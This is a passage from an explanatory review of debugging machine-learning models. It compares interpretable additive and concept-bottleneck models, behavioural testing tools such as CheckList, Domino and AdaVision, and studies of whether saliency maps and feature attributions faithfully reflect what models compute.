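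Other shapes may reflect how doctors treat people. The predicted risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86, and it fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance and activity, that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the model fitted noise, but they could not tell which. They warn that the curves describe correlations, and that retraining with a feature added or removed would change the other curves. A developer can therefore read a curve correctly and still be wrong about the reason for its shape.

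*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, force it to keep rising, or delete it. The tool recalculates accuracy for everyone, for the people the edit affects, and for any group the user chooses. It records each edit so the user can undo it.

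A physician on the team used it on a model trained on data from 26,564 patients at a large hospital to predict which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F for no apparent physiological reason. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, and so started sepsis treatment too late for it to be counted. They flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were. Errors in the records also made the temperature axis start at an impossible 10°F.

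Wang and colleagues removed the drop in risk after age 100 from the pneumonia model. Accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004, because the edited model wrongly classified two more of the 28 affected patients as high-risk. An edit meant to make a model safer can therefore lower its test score. The team did not measure whether patients did better with the edited models.

They also asked seven data scientists who used additive models at work to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models. They could all see what this one did, but they disagreed about what was a fault and what to change. For example, as applicants' debt rose from 0% to 3% of income, the model rated them more likely to repay. Five participants thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the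 five removed the pattern anyway, one of them because a model should not "punish people with no debt". Experiments on people are needed to answer the separate question of whether they catch more mistakes when a model is simple and visible.

### Putting named concepts inside an image model

Additive models suit data in which each feature means something by itself, such as age or temperature. A developer would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. For images, Rudin cites prototype networks, which classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network computes its output from these similarity scores.

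Concept bottleneck models extend this idea to concepts of any kind. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, describe them as having two stages:

image x → concept scores φ(x) = (c₁, …, cₘ) → label h(φ(x))

The first stage, φ, scores the image on m concepts. The second stage, h, is usually a weighted sum that uses only a few of them. If the model misses a lesion, a radiologist can mark it as present, and the second stage recalculates the diagnosis, which may change from benign to malignant. This corrects only that patient's result, and the model will keep making the same mistake until somebody changes it.

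Training the first stage can require people to label every concept in every training image, which is expensive. Newer versions find concepts in the data automatically or use a list of words that an image-and-text model such as CLIP can score. These concepts are more likely to be spurious, although a person can at least see them.

A more serious objection is that concepts leak, meaning that a score can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose the score for "lesion" is slightly higher whenever an X-ray has a hospital tag. The second stage can then use the tag, but a developer reading the list of concepts sees only a sensible medical term.

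### Removing concepts and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra tested whether people could repair such models by rejecting bad concepts. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows birds against artificially chosen backgrounds. Only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set have land behind them, so a model can do well by recognising water. In the other, MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

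Six computer science graduate students each reviewed two kinds of model on both datasets. PIP-Net had learned 100 to 200 visual concepts, and the students saw ten image patches for each. Post-hoc CBM used 10 to 30 concepts, expressed in words. The students marked the concepts they considered spurious, and the researchers compared three ways of using this feedback: deleting the concepts, deleting them and retraining as usual, and a new method called CBDebug.

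CBDebug first uses the model's scores to estimate how strongly each rejected concept appears in each training image. It then shuffles the labels, which breaks the link between concepts and labels, and trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled data from the real data. An image that the classifier gives a probability η of coming from the shuffled set receives a weight of η/(1 − η) in retraining. With one student's feedback, waterbirds on land received an average weight of 7.1, while those on water received 0.6. Finally, CBDebug adds pictures of rejected concepts to some training images, mostly those with low weights, so that these concepts become less useful for predicting the label.

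The table gives average worst-group accuracy.

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, usual retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts made Post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because it had few of them and relied heavily on the spurious ones. Ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts. After the students rejected concepts such as "beach" and "forest", the retrained bird model used "water" and "bamboo" instead.

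CBDebug did better in all four cases, but its largest gain, 26 points, varied widely between sessions (standard deviation 16 points). The students also had an easier job than most developers, because the researchers had told them that the models relied on spurious concepts and had put some likely candidates in Post-hoc CBM's word list. Even so, students who reviewed the same word-based model agreed on only about half of the concepts.

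Part of the improvement also did not require anyone to read the concepts. Learning from Failure, a method that uses no human feedback, raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. These gains were about half of CBDebug's on Waterbirds and nearly three-quarters on MetaShift. When GPT-3.5 replaced the students on a third dataset, about hair colour in photographs of faces, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but the model's average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

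### Whether readability costs accuracy

Developers who use black boxes mainly cite accuracy as their reason. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that interpretable models are as accurate as others in some applications, but call restricting machine learning to them "often a severe limitation". Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an additive model predicted defaults equally well. In an earlier project on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and understanding the results and correcting the data brought larger gains.

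Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. When data are limited, many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. This makes accurate interpretable models plausible in many fields, but it does not guarantee one for any particular dataset, and finding one may take a lot of computation and expertise.

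Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with five black boxes on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model that uses boosted trees. This model scored 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while that black box needed more than 19 minutes.

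Results were more mixed in the largest test, in which Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (*Rethinking GA2Ms*, 2026) ran a new additive model on 300 datasets. The model was competitive, ranking 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. But it uses every pair of features, so a developer would have to inspect 1,035 surfaces for the 46 features of the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues kept only 10 pairs.

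Even a few surfaces may be hard to interpret if they are irregular. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in popular GA2Ms have so many sharp bumps that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative limits every surface to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as a GAM without pairs and came close to ordinary GA2Ms. There may therefore be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of interpretation among the models that researchers call interpretable, even if the most accurate of them can compete with black boxes.

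Black-box models are also improving. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained for use on tables, beat the strongest older method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Developers who want an interpretable model may also have to try several kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking of the methods for classification.

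Additive models may also lose less accuracy when the data changes. Dimitriadis and colleagues held out regions of the data during training, then tested on those regions. On 18 of 22 datasets, their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used black box, though two datasets account for most of the average difference. They deliberately left out cases where a spurious correlation disappears, so the result does not show that an additive model would lose less accuracy at a hospital without tags.

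All of these comparisons use tabular data. For images, Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from, but harder to train. Neither Rudin nor the later comparisons offer an interpretable model that could replace a large language model, which has no short list of meaningful inputs whose effects could be plotted as curves.

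## The case for testing behaviour instead

A patient whose pneumonia goes undetected suffers the same harm whether the model relied on a hospital tag or on something else. If two models gave the same output for every input they could ever receive, patients would fare the same under either, whatever rule each model followed. People who favour behavioural tests conclude that developers should search for inputs on which a model fails and need not work out why it fails.

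Tests also have practical advantages. A hospital can test a model even if the company selling it keeps the internals secret, and developers can rerun the same test on every new version. The result doesn't depend on whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model works.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who helped invent LIME, later led one of the best-known projects on behavioural testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how looking inside a model can mislead. Earlier researchers had found that the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain enough information to recognise names with about 97% accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of BERT trained to spot duplicate questions. When they changed a name in only one question of a duplicate pair, the model still classified the pair as duplicates 35% of the time, so it often failed to use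 the information it had about names.

### Testing one ability at a time

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, CheckList, has the tester draw a grid with a row for each ability the task requires, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. The failure rates below are for Google's commercial model for judging whether a text is positive or negative, as of late 2019.

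| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Write simple sentences such as "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 54.2% |
| Invariance | Change the place name in a tweet | Same output | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | Output no more positive | 34.6% |

The last two types need no labelled data, because the tester only compares the model's outputs before and after the change.

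The tester writes many examples quickly by using templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things produce 1,000 sentences, all with the same correct answer. A language model can suggest words for the blanks.

These tests exposed failures that did not show up in ordinary test data. Two research models were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet both failed simple negation tests. A model for answering questions about a text showed gender bias. When the text stated that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were reversed, it made the mistake only 3.2% of the time. Much stronger language models have since replaced these, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest, but the method works on any model.

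Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a controlled study with 18 people who had at least intermediate experience in language processing. Each had two hours, including time for instructions, to test the duplicate-question model, which beat human accuracy on its benchmark. One group received no guidance, a second received a short list of abilities to test, and a third received both the list and the templates.

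| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious faults found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but helped people find less than one extra serious fault each on average, which suggests that people mainly lacked ideas about what to test.

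The study has some weaknesses. Each group had only six people. A "serious fault" was a failed test that the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity, so two tests that exposed the same problem counted as two faults. The ratings seem reasonable, since someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model used CheckList and found many faults they had not known about, even though they already tested the model extensively. The session had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code.

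### Letting software find the failures

Slice discovery aims to reduce the need to guess in advance where a model fails. The software searches a labelled dataset for groups of similar examples on which the model does badly, and a person then works out what each group has in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual alternative, inspecting heat maps by hand, is slow and prone to confirmation bias.

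1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. **Slice.** The software groups images that have similar lists, the same correct label and the same prediction.
3. **Describe.** It averages the lists in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose own CLIP list best matches what remains.

For the second step, Domino chooses the groups that maximise

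Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is a group, zᵢ is the list for image i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. A larger γ puts more emphasis on grouping the same kind of error, and a smaller one on grouping images that look alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice of the data on which they already knew the model performed poorly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description named the slice correctly in more than a third of cases.

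They also found that on photographs where the model relied on a spurious feature, Domino's grouping did worse than simply sorting images by correct label and prediction. The hospital-tag example shows why such sorting can work. The 50 diseased X-rays that the model misses are exactly the ones without a tag. But a person looking through those 50 images still has to notice that the tag is missing.

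### Whether people interpret the slices correctly

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this last step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and planted no faults in it. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described, for each group, where they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes.

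The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
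| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. The advantage was large, but more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and the students had no reliable way to tell which. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions overall. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

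Johnson and colleagues suggest that the software causes part of this problem by selecting for errors. If a model misses a few photographs of broccoli on pizza and recognises the rest, the software may collect only the misses, and a person will wrongly conclude that pizza causes the errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents software that gathers every example matching a description, so a developer can check a hypothesis on all of them.

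People may do better if they can test their guesses as they go. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool built for this. The user types a description such as "stop sign", the tool retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion, and the user marks the model's failures. The tool then looks for images similar to those failures, and a language model suggests new topics. Forty people each tested a model with the full tool and with a version that searched only by description, spending 15 to 20 minutes on each. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool.

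Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on a strong image classifier. The classifier failed on 28.5% of new images that matched AdaVision's topics. For two versions of Domino, the rates were 7.3% and 8.6%, lower than the 11.5% on the ordinary test set. Many of Domino's descriptions were nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". A more accurate model makes fewer errors on a fixed test set, which makes it harder to find meaningful groups among them.

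The failures AdaVision found also helped repair the classifier. Retraining it on 600 of the images raised its accuracy on the faulty topics from 72.6% to 91.2% without lowering its overall accuracy. Retraining on ordinary images of the same objects raised accuracy on those topics to 82.5%, so about half of the gain didn't require finding the faults.

### Slice discovery in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score better on known slices. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) look for slices in concept bottleneck models by grouping errors that involve the same mistaken concepts. They tested this on Waterbirds, where the weak slices are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. For each slice, they took the group that matched it best and checked the group's ten most typical images. With CB-SLICE, 78% to 83% of these images belonged to the slice, compared with 62% to 72%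 for Domino on the same models. Across the whole group, the figures were 70% to 76% for CB-SLICE and 17% to 24% for Domino, so a developer who looked past the first ten images in Domino's groups would mostly have seen images from outside the slice.

However, the list of concepts for Waterbirds included the background, which made the bias easier for CB-SLICE to find. A developer who has already listed "hospital tag" as a concept has done much of the work of finding that bias. Konforti and colleagues also reported slices that nobody had defined in advance, such as handwritten 3s that a model misread as 2s, but they judged these only by inspecting examples.

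Other projects have changed how people or software define a slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person says whether selected examples belong to a slice, and the software uses the answers to find the rest of the slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) scores how strongly each example fits a hypothesis, then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises.

Researchers still rarely apply Johnson and colleagues' test to these methods. *HiBug2* (2025) includes a study in which all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor, but the study did not measure whether they reached correct conclusions. For medical images, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks ignore differences in how an image was taken. Software that groups images by the network's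 own activations may therefore miss failures that those differences cause.

### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual edit tests a specific suspicion. The tester changes one feature of an input, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the output changes. For the hospital tag, the steps are:

1. Take a random sample of X-rays, both diseased and healthy.
2. Make a copy of each, erasing the tag if there is one and adding it if there isn't.
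3. Run the model on both versions and record the difference.
4. Repeat with an irrelevant patch of the same size, to check that the model isn't just reacting to any edit.

The average effect of the tag is

(1/n) Σ [ f(xᵢ with tag) − f(xᵢ without tag) ]

where f is the model's estimated probability of disease. If the model relies on the tag alone, as in the original example with 1,000 X-rays, swapping the tags reverses every diagnosis, and swapping the irrelevant patches reverses none.

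The calculation resembles what LIME and SHAP do. The main difference is that they vary every part of the input and report which parts matter, whereas a tester chooses the tag in advance and can make sure the edited X-ray looks realistic.

DeGrave and colleagues made edits of this kind when they swapped side markers between X-rays. They also moved the collarbone area to the top edge of an image. This raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19, which supported their suspicion that the model was using the patient's position.

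Some features are harder to cut and paste, so researchers use image generators. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) treats pacemakers and chest drains as possible shortcuts, because doctors often use them to treat the conditions a model is supposed to detect. *RoentMod* (2025) adds single findings to existing X-rays, and its results suggest that leading diagnostic models may use shortcuts. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still reported medical devices after the generator removed them, probably because it had learned to infer them from fluid around the lungs.

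Generators make the results harder to interpret. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a generated image may reflect the generator's assumptions rather than the classifier's. For example, if a generator removed a device from an image but left faint traces, a classifier that still detected the device could be correct. Text is easier to edit cleanly. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had AI agents run thousands of such experiments on language models' prompts.

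### What tests can miss

Defenders of explanations reply that somebody has to think of the right test. The CheckList study supports them, since a short list of ideas more than doubled the number of serious faults people found. Edits have the same limitation, because DeGrave and colleagues knew to swap the side markers only after heat maps had highlighted them. Slice discovery requires people to come up with fewer ideas in advance, but they often misinterpret what it finds.

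A model can also pass every available test and still be faulty. Shortcuts other than the patient's position could also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from hospitals they had not trained on. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that when the commercial models passed simple fairness tests such as "I am a black woman", this showed only that the models were not unfair enough to fail them. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that Domino could give developers a false sense of security.

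It is also hard to ignore a model's reasons completely. Domino described one group of pictures as a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. The description made sense, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it, because the description did not capture the cause of the original errors. To predict which other inputs will fail, a developer needs at least a rough idea of the cause. Some recent testing software tries to identify it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests AI agents, groups their failures by cause and describes each group.

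Such a description is a kind of explanation, but developers can check it by collecting more examples, without looking inside the model. This answers the objection about causes well, but it does not help with a fault that never appears in any test.

### What a fair comparison would require

To compare explanations with tests fairly, researchers would give two similar groups the same faulty model, the same time (including time to learn the tools) and the same freedom to run the model on inputs of their choice. One group would have explanations and the other a testing tool. Neither group would know whether the model had a fault or what it was. Some people in each group would get a sound model instead, so that the researchers could count false alarms.

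None of the studies above meets these conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues gave all three groups equal time and access, but they gave nobody an explanation tool, and two groups got a list of abilities that gave them knowledge the third lacked. Johnson and colleagues compared slices only with random mistakes, and Gao and colleagues compared two versions of their own tool.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues asked 173 people to edit hotel reviews so that a model became less confident in its judgement of whether each review was genuine or fake. Everyone had three minutes per review and could see how each edit changed the model's output. Some people also saw explanations while they practised, but nobody saw them in the test that followed.

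In the test, people who had practised without explanations reduced a BERT-based model's confidence by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The average reduction was 6.1 points for those who had seen LIME's explanations and 10.4 for those who had seen integrated gradients, another kind of feature attribution. Neither result differed significantly from the result without explanations.

One group did much better, at 23.6 points, after seeing highlights and a list of the words most indicative of each class, both taken from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT. People learned something about BERT from this imitation that they had not learned from trying their own edits, although Rudin distrusts imitations of this kind. This suggests that general rules may be more useful to testers than explanations of single predictions. However, Arora and colleagues measured how well people could manipulate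 the model, not whether they could tell that it had a fault, and gave no group a testing tool such as CheckList.

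## Does an explanation report what the model computes?

Rudin's case against post hoc explanation gets stronger the more often explanations are wrong about the model. A developer can miss a fault when an explanation leaves out a hospital tag the model relies on, or see a fault that isn't there when it highlights a tag the model ignores. Researchers don't have the correct explanation of a real neural network to compare against, so they have had to measure faithfulness indirectly.

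### Scrambling the model

An edge detector highlights sharp changes of brightness in an image, so it can outline a bird in a photograph without using a model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output closely resembles the heat maps that some popular explanation methods produce. They proposed a randomisation test to find out whether those heat maps depend on the model.

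1. Compute a heat map for a trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heat map again.
3. Continue down through the layers until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. A second version of the test compared a normal network's heat maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

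The team tested methods based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

| Method | How it scores the image | Effect of scrambling the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient for each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the maps from a late layer of the network by their gradients | Map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Uses gradients, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
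| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous methods together | Almost no change |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |

The formula for Integrated Gradients explains its odd result:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, x̄ is the blank baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the image fades in. Only the integral depends on the model. The factor in front of it is the image, so the bird remains visible even when the integral is meaningless. After the team scrambled the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero, but a person looking at the map would probably not have noticed the change.

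### Objections to the test

Later researchers agreed that an explanation should depend on the model, but disputed the conclusions about particular methods. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the factor in front of the integral in Integrated Gradients, and the similarity between the maps before and after scrambling fell by almost half. On a text classifier, the method's explanations changed after scrambling with or without that factor, so a method that fails the test on photographs may pass it on text.

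*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributed the failures to the choice of task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, an untrained network may respond to the digit too, in which case a correct heat map would look the same before and after training. Yona and Greenfeld therefore placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, so Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

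Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a more mathematical case. Their team includes several of the Berlin researchers who found the source tag on the horse pictures, and the method used there, layer-wise relevance propagation, does poorly on the test. They point out that a common measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

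(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Noise therefore gets an excellent score, although it explains nothing.

Binder and colleagues also argue that scrambling the top layers should not change everything in an explanation. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the scrambled upper part. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, the network cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful explanation will therefore give the lake a low score both before and after the scrambling. When they blurred regions of the image to see which ones mattered to the output, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation both identified those regions better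 than the plain gradient did.

This last argument is convincing for partly scrambled networks. But Adebayo and colleagues eventually randomized every layer, and Guided Backpropagation's heat maps still hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld offer a better explanation of that result. If an X-ray is mostly lungs, a heat map might highlight the lungs whether or not the network has been trained, so it gives a developer little evidence that the trained network works properly.

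Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depended heavily on the similarity measure. After scrambling, one kind of map had a similarity of 0.963 to the original by one measure, but the top-scoring tenths of the two maps overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would produce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task.

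### What the scores can't settle

A developer may be unable to answer their question with a score, even if the score depends on the model and follows its definition exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every feature attribution method with two properties.

- **Complete.** The scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
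- **Linear.** If a model is the sum of simpler functions, its scores are the sums of the scores for those functions. In a model that adds up one function per feature, each feature's score then comes from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient or LIME in its usual form, because neither is complete.

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the problem with functions of the form axⁿ − x. One such function is f(x) = 2x² − x. With a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 0.4, a complete method must give x, the only feature, a score of f(0.4) − f(0) = −0.08. The slope at 0.4 is +0.6, so raising x slightly raises the output, but a developer who sees the negative score might conclude that raising x would lower it. The score and the slope have opposite signs for every x between 0.25 and 0.5.

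A second model, g(x) = −0.2x, also has a score of −0.08 at x = 0.4, but raising x lowers its output. The two models respond to x in opposite ways near this input, so no rule for interpreting the score can distinguish them. The same construction works for one feature among thousands, because linearity lets the other features' functions stay the same. A neural network can compute either version.

The theorem states this in terms of two error rates. Suppose a developer uses the scores to decide whether a model has behaviour A or behaviour B near an input. Let sensitivity be the chance of answering A when A is true, and specificity the chance of answering B when B is true, each for the model on which the developer's rule does worst. Then

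sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A developer who ignored the scores and answered A at random 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. The result applies to questions about how a model responds to small changes, whether it uses a spurious feature, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

This worst-case result shows that SHAP is no better than guessing on some models, but not that this is true of a typical model. The example also relies on a feature that can take many values, whereas a hospital tag is either present or absent. In a model that only adds up its features, SHAP would measure the tag's effect correctly.

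But features can also interact. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of disease:

| | No lesion | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **No tag** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Tag** | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For an X-ray with both, the tag lowers the probability by 0.3 if it is added first and raises it by 0.3 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, zero. A developer would see no sign of the tag in the explanation, yet erasing it from that X-ray lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5.

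Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model to answer it. For f above, two runs are enough to show that the output rises from about −0.086 at x = 0.39 to −0.074 at x = 0.41. Harder questions take more runs. Like other behavioural tests, this one works only if somebody has thought to ask the question.

### Experiments with known answers

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested how badly attribution methods do in practice. They built datasets in which a model could succeed only by using a planted feature. One of the researchers was Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who co-developed LIME and CheckList.

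They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves were no help in predicting the labels. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. Any model that scored well had to be using the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, and the team measured what share of the total attribution fell on the altered region:

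share = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. A perfect method would score nearly 100%, and a random map would score whatever fraction of the image the region covers. SHAP did best of the five methods, which also included LIME and GradCAM. On average, it put 69% of its attribution on a region that covered 40% of the image.

SHAP scored the altered region a little over three times as highly per unit of area as the rest of the image. That is a useful hint, but almost a third of the attribution fell on pixels that could not have helped the model. The results also varied with the kind of alteration, which a developer looking for an unknown fault would not know. SHAP detected larger watermarks better, but developers most need help with the ones they would otherwise overlook.

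The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that the model had relied on its absence. In the hospital example, the model classifies a patient as healthy because there is no tag. A heat map for an ill patient it misses might highlight nothing unusual, even though these missed cases matter most.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, the weights that some language models use to combine words, which many people had interpreted as explanations. They labeled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The model was more than 97% accurate, so it must have relied on these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the attention.

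Models built to select a few words and classify using only those did much better, and usually selected the right words. But when similar words that did not predict the label were added, these models often selected some of them too. The selection therefore includes every word the model used to classify, but the model may not have needed all of them.

Some explanation methods also highlight features that do not matter. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) trained pairs of models so that the researchers knew which one relied more on a feature, and found that some methods were more likely than others to make this error. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a subtler case, in which a model uses a variable unrelated to the label to cancel out noise. If one sensor records signal plus noise and another records only the noise, a good model subtracts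 the second from the first. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the second sensor some importance. The model does use this sensor, but a developer could easily mistake it for a spurious feature.

Designing a fair experiment is difficult. Zhou and colleagues re-examined the 2020 debugging study by Adebayo's group, which had paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. They found that a model could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so nobody could be sure which it had used. Experiments that delete features can mislead when features are redundant. If a model predicts disease whenever an image contains either a tag or a metal token, deleting only one of the two doesn't change the prediction, and the deleted one wrongly appears irrelevant. Zech and colleagues' hospital detector had this kind of redundancy.

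### When methods disagree

Developers rarely know the correct explanation of a prediction, but they can compare several explanations of it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

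The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

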